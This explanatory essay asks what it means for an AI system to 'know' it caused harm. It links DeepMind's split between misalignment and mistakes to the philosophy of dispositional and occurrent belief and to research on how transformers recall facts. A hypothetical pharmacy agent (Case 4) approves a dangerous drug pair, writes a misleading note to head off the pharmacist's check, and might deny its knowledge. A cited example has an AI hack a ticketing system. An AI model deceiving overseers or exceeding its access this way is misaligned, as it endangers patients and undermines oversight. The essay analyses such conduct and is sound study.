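# Dispositional and occurrent knowledge in judging harmful acts by AI systems

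## The question of what an AI knew when it caused harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions and also carry out tasks such as running code, booking travel and renewing prescriptions. When such an act harms someone, the people who have to prevent a repetition need to determine what kind of failure it was. One way to classify these failures is by whether the system knew that its act would do harm its developer did not want. The answer depends on what counts as knowing. Philosophers distinguish beliefs that a mind merely holds from beliefs that are active at a given moment, and a fact can be present in an AI system in one of these ways but not the other.

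### Misalignment and mistakes

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how the laboratory plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as a system at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes four areas of risk and distinguishes two of them, misalignment and mistakes, by what the system knew. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Misalignment, in the paper's short definition, occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake occurs when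 a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know that those outputs would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend.

Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, although it knows the answers are wrong. For a mistake, they imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and, unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut.

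Shah and colleagues sort pathways to harm into the four areas according to which countermeasures can block them. They ask who, if anyone, has bad intent because a hostile human and a hostile AI call for different defences. They aren't trying to apportion blame, though some of the vocabulary suggests it (the overview diagram labels the AI "an adversary" under misalignment and says "no single agent is at fault" under structural risks). Against misalignment they propose better oversight during training and a second line of defence that treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on its access. Mistakes involve no adversary, so they expect standard safety engineering to suffice: testing, more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that verify each action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages. They also judge severe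 harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely, and put it outside the paper's scope. On paper, then, whether the AI knew it was causing harm determines whether a failure falls under the laboratory's main safety programme or ordinary engineering.

Shah and colleagues warn that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real scenarios will mix them. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human. For a single output and a single harm, though, misalignment and mistake are mutually exclusive if "know" has the same meaning in both definitions, because misalignment requires that the system knew about the harm and mistake requires that it didn't. The short definitions don't specify what "know" means. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions rely on a very expansive notion of knowing, which they later explain in terms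 of "intrinsic reasons", factors behind an output that lie in the system or its training.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's own blog post about the paper, defines misalignment differently from the paper, as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. It also uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes". Its example of misalignment is a system asked to book cinema tickets that hacks the ticketing system to get seats already taken. An investigator following the post's wording would ask what goal the system was pursuing, while one following the paper's would ask what it knew, which requires a rough idea of where knowledge could be in such a system.

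### The parts of a language model

Most of the systems at issue run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. An AI model is the engine. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filter. An AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight.

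A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights over enormous amounts of text. In ordinary use, they then stay the same for every user and purpose. If a model has learned from its training that two medicines should not be taken together, what it learned is somewhere in the weights.

Activations are the temporary values that the model computes from its weights while it processes a particular input. The input arrives as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives the standard form of the two additions, which in a simpler notation look like this:

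$$m_{i,l} = h_{i,l} + A_l(h_{1,l}, \ldots, h_{i,l}), \qquad h_{i,l+1} = m_{i,l} + F_l(m_{i,l})$$

Here $h_{i,l}$ is the activation for token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and $m_{i,l}$ is the value halfway through that layer. Attention ($A_l$) first brings in information from that token and the ones before it, then a small network ($F_l$) works on the result at that position alone. The weights are the numbers inside $A_l$ and $F_l$, and they are the same for every input, while $h$ and $m$ change with each text. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

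A forward pass is one run of the model from input to probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) pictures the computation as a grid, with token positions running left to right and layers running upward. Information flows only up and to the right, so if a text names two drugs, the activations at positions before the second name cannot depend on the pair.

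Besides its weights, the model has only the text in its context window to work with: the instructions, the messages so far and its own earlier output. Engineers also use "context window" to mean the limit on that text's length. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that every model has a hard limit on the number of tokens it can process at once, and that the quality of its reasoning can decline as the text grows, well before it reaches that limit. An agent's context normally starts with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed there by the agent software. The context also includes descriptions of the tools the agent may use.

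The application resends all of this each time it calls the model. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), which deals with coding assistants, nothing persists on the model's side between calls. So if someone asks an agent on Tuesday whether it knew about a danger on Monday, the agent computes a new answer from its weights and whatever text of Monday's work is still in the context, rather than looking back at Monday's activations. A correct answer shows what the model can produce on Tuesday when asked.

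Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer or action. This text becomes part of the context, so the model can draw on it when generating later tokens. However, the activations behind a decision may carry information that is not in the text.

### A pharmacy agent and a dangerous pair of drugs

Prescription renewal is a convenient example because the facts are public and the stakes are easy to grasp. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI service called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported at the launch that if the AI finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription directly to the patient's pharmacy. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the pilot covers about 190 medicines, including cholesterol drugs. Under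 the pilot's design, the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions are sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then renews prescriptions without physician review unless its own rules call for a clinician.

The Utah pilot has not got very far along that path. Doctronic reported to the state that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt in the spring, before the state released those data. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's reason was the risk of automatically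 renewing medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. Doctronic reports no adverse events.

The following example uses real drugs but a hypothetical agent, and nothing in it describes Doctronic. Simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and clarithromycin is an antibiotic. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Zocor, a brand of simvastatin, revised August 2023, forbids taking the two together. A patient who cannot avoid the antibiotic should stop taking simvastatin until the course is over. *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, by Malone, Horn and colleagues, explains why. The body clears simvastatin partly through an enzyme, CYP3A4, and relies to some extent on a transport protein to move the drug into the liver. Clarithromycin inhibits both, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and may damage muscle.

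The risk of muscle disease rises with the dose of the drug. In the trials cited on the FDA label, which covered 24,747 patients, muscle disease affected about 0.03% of those taking 20 mg a day and 0.61% of those taking 80 mg, a twentyfold difference for four times the dose. The severe form, rhabdomyolysis, is a breakdown of muscle that can injure the kidneys and has in rare cases killed patients.

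Suppose a patient takes 40 mg of simvastatin every evening. A doctor prescribes clarithromycin for her chest infection, and both orders reach an AI agent that checks prescriptions for a pharmacy. Its system prompt contains instructions to hold any dangerous combination for the pharmacist and to attach a short note to each decision. The agent approves both drugs. The patient takes them together, her muscle tissue breaks down, and her kidneys fail.

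The developer's wishes are in the system prompt, so the only doubt is whether the pharmacy agent grasped the harm. Both drug names are in the context, unlike in a hospital case that Shah and colleagues mention, where doctors pass on key information by word of mouth and the AI sees only the digital records. The context contains no reference text on interactions, so any information about the danger has to come from the agent's own weights. A careful designer might well supply such a text. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a dispatcher that routes every block of text headed "Drug Interactions" to a specialist agent, which must return the source passage with each fact it extracts. The pharmacy agent writes no chain of thought. Since the combination raises a risk without making injury certain, "knowing of the danger"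 here means knowing that the two drugs are dangerous together, which is as much as a human pharmacist could know.

### The four cases

In Case 1 the model never learned of the danger. Its training text happened to contain nothing useful about the pair, and no prompt elicits the fact. The model approves the order and writes a routine note saying that both items are approved.

The agent in Case 2 writes the same note. When an investigator later asks it whether a patient may take simvastatin with clarithromycin, it correctly answers no and explains why. During the approval, however, nothing in its activations represented the danger. It processed the two drug names, the doses and the patient's details, but it did not use the fact stored in its weights that would have stopped the order.

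Case 3 differs only in the agent's activations, which represent the danger while it processes the order. This representation has no effect on the output. If someone had deleted it halfway through the forward pass, the agent would have produced the same approval and the same note.

Case 4 is the most troubling. The agent represents the danger, and that representation shapes its output. It approves the order and writes that it has reviewed the drug interactions and found nothing of concern, and that the pharmacist need not check. It chooses those words because a plainer note might have led the pharmacist to look.

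| | Danger stored in the weights | Danger represented during the approval | Representation affects what the agent does | Did it know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Case 2 | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Case 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Case 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The example stipulates the facts in the table, but an investigator would have to find them out. The pharmacy's records would help very little, because Cases 1, 2 and 3 leave the same approval and the same note. Questioning the agent afterwards would distinguish Case 1 from Cases 2 and 3, but not Case 2 from Case 3, since both agents give the right answer. In Case 4, questioning may mislead the investigator, because an agent that words a note to avoid a check may also deny knowing anything.

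In Case 1 the agent clearly did not know about the danger, so in DeepMind's terms the harm is a mistake. Any complaint that a pharmacy should never have used a model so ignorant of common drugs is a complaint about the people who deployed it. In Case 4 the agent clearly did know. It could not have steered the pharmacist's attention away from the danger unless information about the danger was guiding what it wrote, and the system prompt had told it to do the opposite. This makes the harm misalignment on any ordinary reading of "knowingly".

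People disagree about whether the agent in Case 2 knew that the drugs do not mix. Those inclined to say it knew can point to how we talk about human beings. If a pharmacist who passed her examination last month approves the same pair on a busy afternoon, we say that she knew the drugs do not mix but didn't think of it. Those inclined to say the agent did not know can point to the approval itself. Nothing that went into that decision concerned the danger, and on this order the agent was no better placed than the agent in Case 1.

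That second line of thought doesn't help with Case 3, where a representation of the danger was active at the moment of approval. Someone who denies knowledge in Case 2 because nothing was active must either accept it in Case 3 or add a requirement, presumably that the information affect the decision. This requirement has some merit, because if the agent would have acted identically without the representation, it is unclear why we should say that the agent knew of the danger rather than that some part of its machinery carried the information. But people also sometimes have a danger in mind and go ahead as if they didn't, and we don't usually conclude that they were unaware of it.

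The number of approvals that count as misalignment depends on the definition of knowledge. If a stored fact is enough, three of the four count. If the fact must be represented at the time, two do, and if it must also affect the decision, only Case 4 does. Depending on the definition, a laboratory following DeepMind's scheme would treat the agent in Case 2 either as an untrusted insider to monitor or as a fallible tool that needs an interaction checker, although the patient's injury is the same either way.

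## Dispositional and occurrent belief

A woman who learned at school that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while she is cooking or asleep. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, or standing, because she holds it whether or not it is active at the time. When someone asks her what the capital of France is and the answer comes to mind, the belief becomes occurrent, or active, while remaining dispositional.

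The terms "dispositional" and "occurrent" come from a more general contrast between dispositions and occurrences. Eric Schwitzgebel's entry *Belief* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a runner. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first sentence is about what would happen under the right conditions, so it is false if there are no conditions in which she would run that fast.

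In *The Dispositional Analysis*, a lecture published by the Gifford Archives, H. H. Price shows why we need the dispositional sense of belief. He had believed for many years that Rome dates from 753 BC, but for nearly all of that time he was thinking about something else. If people believed only what they were thinking about, they would lose most of their beliefs every time they fell asleep. Price adds that a disposition need not last long. A motorist on a hot afternoon may believe for a second or two that there is a pool of water on the road, before realising it is a mirage.

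Many philosophers explain the two kinds of belief in terms of memory. On this storage picture, someone who learns a fact stores an inner representation of it in memory. The belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves the representation to reason or plan with, and stops being occurrent when the mind moves on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for several days. Then a video about molluscs reminds Kai of the fact, and Kai mentions it to their daughter. We would naturally say that Kai had the belief all along and that it caused the remark. In a language model, the weights seem to correspond to the memory store and the activations to what is retrieved from it, but whether the comparison holds depends on how models work.

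### Facts in memory that people cannot reach

On the storage picture, a fact can be in memory but not be recalled when needed. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, measured how often this happens. They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929 of them. Each list gave the names of categories, each followed by one, two or four words, such as "crimes" followed by treason and theft. Lists had 12, 24 or 48 words to remember, making nine types of list in all. The students heard their list once and then wrote down all the words they could recall. Half had booklets with the category names printed inside, and the other half had only numbered blank lines.

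The students didn't know in advance which booklet they would get, so both halves learned the words under the same conditions, and any difference in recall had to come from the test. The students with category names recalled more words from each of the nine lists, although the difference was not statistically significant for the 12-word list with four words per category. The difference was largest for the 48-word list in which every word had its own category. Students with category names recalled 19.8 more words (126%) from that list than the other students did, or roughly 36 words compared with 16.

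Everyone then took a second test, this time with the category names. The students who had already seen the names recalled about as many words as before (an average of 21.20, against 21.17). Those who had started with blank lines now recalled significantly more on every list except the same short one. They hadn't heard the words again between the tests, so the extra words must have been in memory during the first test. Tulving and Pearlstone describe such words as available but not accessible.

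A student who sees the heading "crimes" might guess "theft" without remembering it. The check for this used the 24-word list with four words per category, which had the smallest of the significant differences between the groups. On that list, students given the category names got 1.7 more words right on average than students without them. Based on published data on which words people associate with each category, lucky guesses would explain only about 0.16 of a word.

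Access also varies when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three occasions.

These results bear on Case 2, in which the pharmacy agent approves simvastatin with clarithromycin and later explains correctly why nobody should take them together. The investigator's question works like a category name because it puts the two drugs side by side and asks whether the combination is safe, although the order also contained both names. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the fact was available to the agent, but much weaker evidence that it was accessible during the approval. The agent might also have worked out the answer only when asked, which raises a problem similar to the students' guessing.

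### Beliefs people hold and beliefs they would form

Most people agree at once that the solar system has fewer than 127 planets, though hardly anyone has considered it. It would be odd if memory contained separate entries for "fewer than 9", "fewer than 10" and so on. Representationalists, who hold that a belief requires an inner representation, usually respond by distinguishing explicit from implicit belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes something explicitly if their mind contains a representation with that content, and implicitly if they can swiftly derive it from something they believe explicitly. For example, you believe explicitly that there are eight planets, and implicitly that there are fewer than ten. Because swiftness is a matter of degree, there is no sharp boundary between what a person implicitly believes and what they could work out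 but do not yet believe.

Some philosophers call implicit beliefs "dispositional", which can be confusing because explicit beliefs can be dispositional too. Kai's belief about snails was explicit, and it was merely dispositional during the days when Kai wasn't thinking about it. Psychologists use "implicit" in another sense, for memories that affect performance without conscious recollection. For example, a person who has forgotten a list of word pairs such as bird/truck may find them easier to learn the second time, which shows that some memory of them remained.

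Robert Audi, in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), argues that we should not credit people with believing everything they would accept if asked. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds and can retrieve from memory, whereas a disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person does not yet hold. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) quotes Daniel Dennett's example that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which practically everyone accepts on hearing it. Those who count anything a person can quickly infer as a belief will say that these people believed it all along, but on Audi's view they only had a disposition to believe it.

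Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can sometimes distinguish stored beliefs from those inferred when needed. Other things being equal, retrieving a stored representation takes less time than drawing an inference. Someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should therefore be faster to confirm that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that reaction times alone aren't conclusive, because recalling the password for a website you haven't used in years may take longer than inferring that the universe contains more atoms than there have been Presidents Bush.

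The same difficulty can arise in the pharmacy. Suppose that the agent's training text never mentioned simvastatin and clarithromycin together, but stated in one place that the body clears simvastatin partly through the enzyme CYP3A4 and in another that clarithromycin inhibits this enzyme. When the investigator asks about the pair, the agent combines the two facts and answers correctly. A theorist who counts swiftly derivable facts as beliefs could say that the agent already believed the combination was dangerous. For Audi, the agent would have had only a disposition to believe this, and would have formed the belief only during the investigation. The transcript would look the same as in the original Case 2, where the agent had stored the fact that the combination was dangerous. A correct answer after the event therefore doesn't prove that the agent had stored the fact, and this problem arises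 before the question of whether stored knowledge is enough for misalignment.

### Active but not necessarily conscious

In *Occurrent States* (2018), Gary Bartlett argues that occurrent states are active states. He rejects the common definition of occurrent beliefs as the ones a person is conscious of. He also rejects another common account, on which an occurrent state is the manifestation of a disposition, in the way that breaking is a manifestation of fragility.

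One problem with the appeal to consciousness is that beliefs seem to have some of their effects unconsciously. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a well-known experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith in which people spent time on the pointless task of turning knobs and were then paid either $20 or $1 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later said that they had liked the task more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that a dollar was too little to justify a lie, so these participants' belief that they had lied for no good reason clashed with their belief that they were good people. They resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task really had been fun, without being aware of the reasoning. If that is right, both of the conflicting beliefs affected the participants at a particular time, although the participants were not conscious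 of the effect. A definition based on consciousness would count these beliefs as merely dispositional, like a sleeper's belief about Paris.

Defining occurrent states as manifestations has other problems. Gilbert Ryle observed that a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin will skate warily, shudder and warn other people. All of this manifests the belief, but wary skating is not an occurrent belief. Conversely, a thought can cross someone's mind once without expressing any settled tendency.

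Bartlett's definition also works for machines, because whether a state is active depends on what it does in a system's processing. An investigator can look in the pharmacy agent's activations for evidence that information about the drug combination was active while the agent processed the order, whether or not the agent experiences anything. Someone who equates occurrent with conscious would first have to establish whether the agent is conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

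The meaning of "active" is less clear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as occurrent when their contents are activated, for example by entering working memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes retrieval "for active deployment in reasoning or planning", which seems to require more than activation. The difference hardly matters for people, because what they have in mind usually plays some part in what they are doing, but it matters for Case 3. There, the agent's activations represent the danger, but the representation does not affect the output. The representation is active in the first sense, but the agent does not deploy it in deciding about the order.

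### Inner representations and patterns of response

Calling a state active does not establish that it is a belief. Representationalists think a creature believes there is beer in the fridge if it has a representation with that content, stored and ready for use in reasoning. Dispositionalists think the right pattern of actual and possible responses is enough, whatever produces it.

In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) defends dispositionalism. On this view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to go there when you want one, to be surprised if you find none, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and so on. He imagines an alien, Alpha-1, that does all this, though humans know nothing about how its mind works. Schwitzgebel thinks this should be enough for us to say that Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge. A representationalist would say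 that whether it does depends on what is inside the alien.

An old objection to dispositionalism is that people can hide what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Modern dispositionalists reply that the relevant dispositions include private responses, such as the disapproval he feels and what he says to himself. A dispositionalist can't assume that an AI agent has feelings, and so has to rely on what the agent does and the conclusions it draws.

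Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions cannot explain how beliefs cause behaviour. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it. They argue that a disposition to behave likewise produces no behaviour until a mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. This fits Case 2 well, where the fact in the agent's weights did not help the patient because nothing in the approval activated it.

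Schwitzgebel accepts that stored representations might explain why people respond as they do, which brings the two views closer together. But he thinks that if representationalists say a system has a stored representation whenever it responds as a believer would, their view becomes a form of dispositionalism. If they instead make specific claims about how the mind stores its contents, those claims may be false. He suspects that the real architecture is far more complicated than sentences in a store, and compares it to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems. Researchers with access to a language model can still test specific claims about how it stores its contents, because they can read and change every number in it.

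Which machines can have beliefs also depends on the theory of belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thermostats and chess computers counted as having beliefs in the older literature only on strongly dispositionalist views, or in a derivative sense. Large language models may have beliefs under a wider range of theories if their representations of the world are complex enough.

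### Why some philosophers deny that there are occurrent beliefs

A strict dispositionalist has reason to reject the phrase "occurrent belief". If believing something consists in having a pattern of dispositions, a passing thought can manifest that pattern but cannot be the pattern itself. Price contrasts belief with fear. A man who fears adders feels fear when he meets one, so "fear" names both the disposition and the episode, whereas on the dispositional analysis "believe" names only the disposition.

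Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, supports this with an observation about English. We say that Corina runs and also that she is running, but we don't say that Armando "is believing" that New York may not exist in 200 years. He thinks the grammar reflects a real difference. Corina stops running when she finishes her workout, but Armando does not stop believing when he turns to something else. Schwitzgebel calls the momentary event of taking something to be true a "judgement".

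The disagreement is more than verbal if, as Schwitzgebel argues, people sometimes judge something to be true without fully believing it. He argues that the phrase "occurrent belief" hides this possibility. He compares it to calling the breaking of a vase "occurrent fragility", which nobody does, because things that are not fragile sometimes break too.

Juliet, one of his examples, is a philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. Kaipeng accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he fears pain. Na is convinced that claims about taste cannot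 be true or false, but she still thinks her husband is simply mistaken when he says that Budweiser tastes better than Guinness.

The example closest to the pharmacy case is that of Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will close for a month and immediately realises that he needs another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same thing the day after.

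Schwitzgebel holds that these people are in between having the belief in question and lacking it. He compares them to his computer, which is stable except after a print job. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but he should say it isn't if a friend wants to print her dissertation on it. A full answer would describe when the computer crashes, but whether he should simply call it stable depends on why someone is asking.

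Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that there is usually a fact of the matter, and that the stories leave out the details needed to determine it. In their view, people keep their beliefs in separate stores that may contradict each other, and different activities draw on different stores. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never brought the three beliefs together. On this account, Juliet has both egalitarian beliefs, which her speech and conscious planning draw on, and racist beliefs, which influence her less deliberate behaviour. Ben stored the fact about the bridge but failed to access it. Access comes in degrees, since representations vary in how easily they can be reached, how many parts of the mind can reach them, and how wide a range of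 cues they respond to.

Both sides would agree that the agent in Case 2 gives the right answer about the drugs when asked but approves them together when not asked. Schwitzgebel's approach would treat this as another in-between case. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account also distinguishes a failure of storage from a failure of access, which an engineer needs to do. The agent in Case 1 has to learn the fact, while the agent in Case 2 already has it and needs something that makes it reliably use the fact when handling an order. Describing only the agents' behavior would show that just one of them can answer the question, but it would not explain why that agent approved the order.

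### From belief to knowledge

Google DeepMind's definitions refer to what a system knows rather than what it believes, but most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so the distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief applies directly to knowledge. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticised this analysis in 1963, and most later accounts modify it but still require belief. A person has dispositional knowledge of whatever they know while thinking about something else, and that knowledge is occurrent when it is active. In the pharmacy example, the danger is real, and we can suppose that the model learned of it from sound medical sources, so the dispute about Cases 2 and 3 is over the belief part of knowledge.

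Schwitzgebel doubts that knowledge requires belief. After turning round at the bridge, Ben could truthfully say both "I knew the bridge was closed" and "I forgot the bridge was closed". Schwitzgebel suggests that knowledge may be something like a capacity and belief something like a tendency. Someone may know that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou even if they usually struggle to recall it. He cites early survey research by Blake Myers-Schulz in which most undergraduates agreed that a person can know something without believing it, though the survey did not ask about cases like Ben's. If knowledge is a capacity, the agent in Case 2 knew that the two drugs are dangerous together, because it could say so when asked.

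However, this does not make the harm in Case 2 misalignment. Although Ben knew that the bridge was closed, few people would say that he knowingly drove towards a closed bridge. People know things even when they are asleep, but "knowingly" describes how someone acts. DeepMind's short definitions use "knowingly" for misalignment and "know" for mistakes. If we take these words in their everyday sense and treat knowledge as a capacity, the approval in Case 2 was neither a mistake, because the agent knew of the danger, nor misalignment, because it did not act knowingly. To close this gap, a laboratory would have to specify one kind of knowledge and use it in both definitions.

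## Facts stored in a model's weights

The storage picture of belief seems to fit language models well. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a neural network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent attitudes in its activations. (Attitudes include desires and intentions as well as beliefs.) Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the same distinction but write of "representations" instead of attitudes. Neither work argues for the mapping at length. Chalmers states it in two parentheses, and Goldstein and Levinstein state it in a footnote.

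On this mapping, the pharmacy agent in Case 1 has no belief about the pair of drugs, while the agent in Case 2 has a dispositional belief that never becomes occurrent during the approval. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so one of his suggestions is to record only occurrent attitudes. Such a log would contain no entry about the danger in either case, so researchers could easily miss the difference between them.

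The mapping also has no obvious place for the context window. If the pharmacy's system prompt said "never dispense simvastatin with clarithromycin", the agent could use that fact all day even if its weights contained nothing about it.

### Stored states that do not respond to evidence

One objection to treating stored facts as beliefs draws on an argument about people. If you believe there is coffee made and then see that the pot is empty, you ought to change your mind. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that people can only have such an obligation if they can meet it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. Helton concludes that a mental state its owner cannot revise is not a belief, though it may be a supposition or a pretence. The condition is fairly undemanding, since the person need not be inclined to revise the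 belief or able to revise it at will, and becoming less confident counts as revising it. But the condition applies to dispositional states as well as occurrent ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that, on Helton's view, the states encoded in a model's weights would not be beliefs because the weights normally stay fixed after training. They reply that models do learn within a conversation. For example, a model will often give a better answer about Marie Curie's nationality if the user first supplies Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities on each example and found that GPT-2 improved with more examples in a similar way.

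Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this reply defends only occurrent beliefs, and conclude that Helton's argument could allow models to have occurrent beliefs while lacking dispositional ones. The weights would hold unchanging representations that can guide action and inference but are under no obligation to respond to evidence. Suppose the pharmacy pastes a (fictional) bulletin into the agent's context reporting that new trials showed simvastatin and clarithromycin to be safe together. The agent may accept this for the rest of the session, but a new session without the bulletin will start from the old view. The developer could retrain the model, but this would not meet Helton's requirement that the believer make the revision, because engineers would be making it.

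If Helton is right, and knowledge requires belief, no model with fixed weights has dispositional knowledge. The harm in Case 2 would then be a mistake, and we could conclude this without examining the agent. That conclusion seems too quick. A second pharmacy agent could approve the same order for the same reasons, but run on software that adjusts its weights every night in response to evidence. On Helton's view, the second agent could have had a belief about the danger and the first could not, even though they handled the order identically. The ability to revise matters when engineers want to correct an agent, but it has little bearing on what went wrong with one order.

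To avoid disputes of this kind, Chalmers proposes that researchers describe AI systems in terms of "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature of a room even if it has no beliefs. "Stored fact" is a similar term, and it applies to the danger in Case 2 whether or not Helton's condition rules out calling it a belief.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

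The storage picture also makes a claim about mechanism, which researchers can test. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention with small feed-forward networks, as described earlier. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and proposed that each layer works as a large collection of simple memories. In their account, a layer turns its input $x$ into an output as follows:

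$$F(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each memory $i$ consists of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both lists of numbers in the weights. The layer compares $x$ with every key. The function $f$ keeps positive matches and sets negative ones to zero, which gives each memory a coefficient. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. A key detects a pattern in the text, and its value makes certain next words more likely.

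Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often concerned a subject, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top prediction matched the word that came next in its key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

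The formula suggests how the agent in Case 2 could have a fact stored in its weights without using it. If the order does not match the relevant keys, their coefficients are zero and the corresponding values add nothing to the output. The investigator's question produces a different $x$, which may match. This account is simplified, because facts do not seem to be stored in separate slots. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and that in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory.

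In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of a model matter when it recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they recorded all the activations. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". In the restoration run, they added the same noise but put back a single activation from the clean run. If that activation restores the right answer, it must carry much of the information the model needs.

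Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, whose contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls a fact in three steps. By the middle layers, the activation at the last token of "Space Needle" encodes the subject of the text. In response, the feed-forward layers add what the model has memorised about the Space Needle, including its city. Attention in the higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

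The danger in the pharmacy example involves two drugs, so it may be harder to recall than a fact about one drug. When the model processes the word "clarithromycin" in the order, attention must bring in enough information about simvastatin for the activation to resemble the patterns that trigger recall of the interaction. This is more likely when the model is asked whether the two drugs are safe together than when it is given a list of drugs, doses and patient details.

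### Editing a single fact

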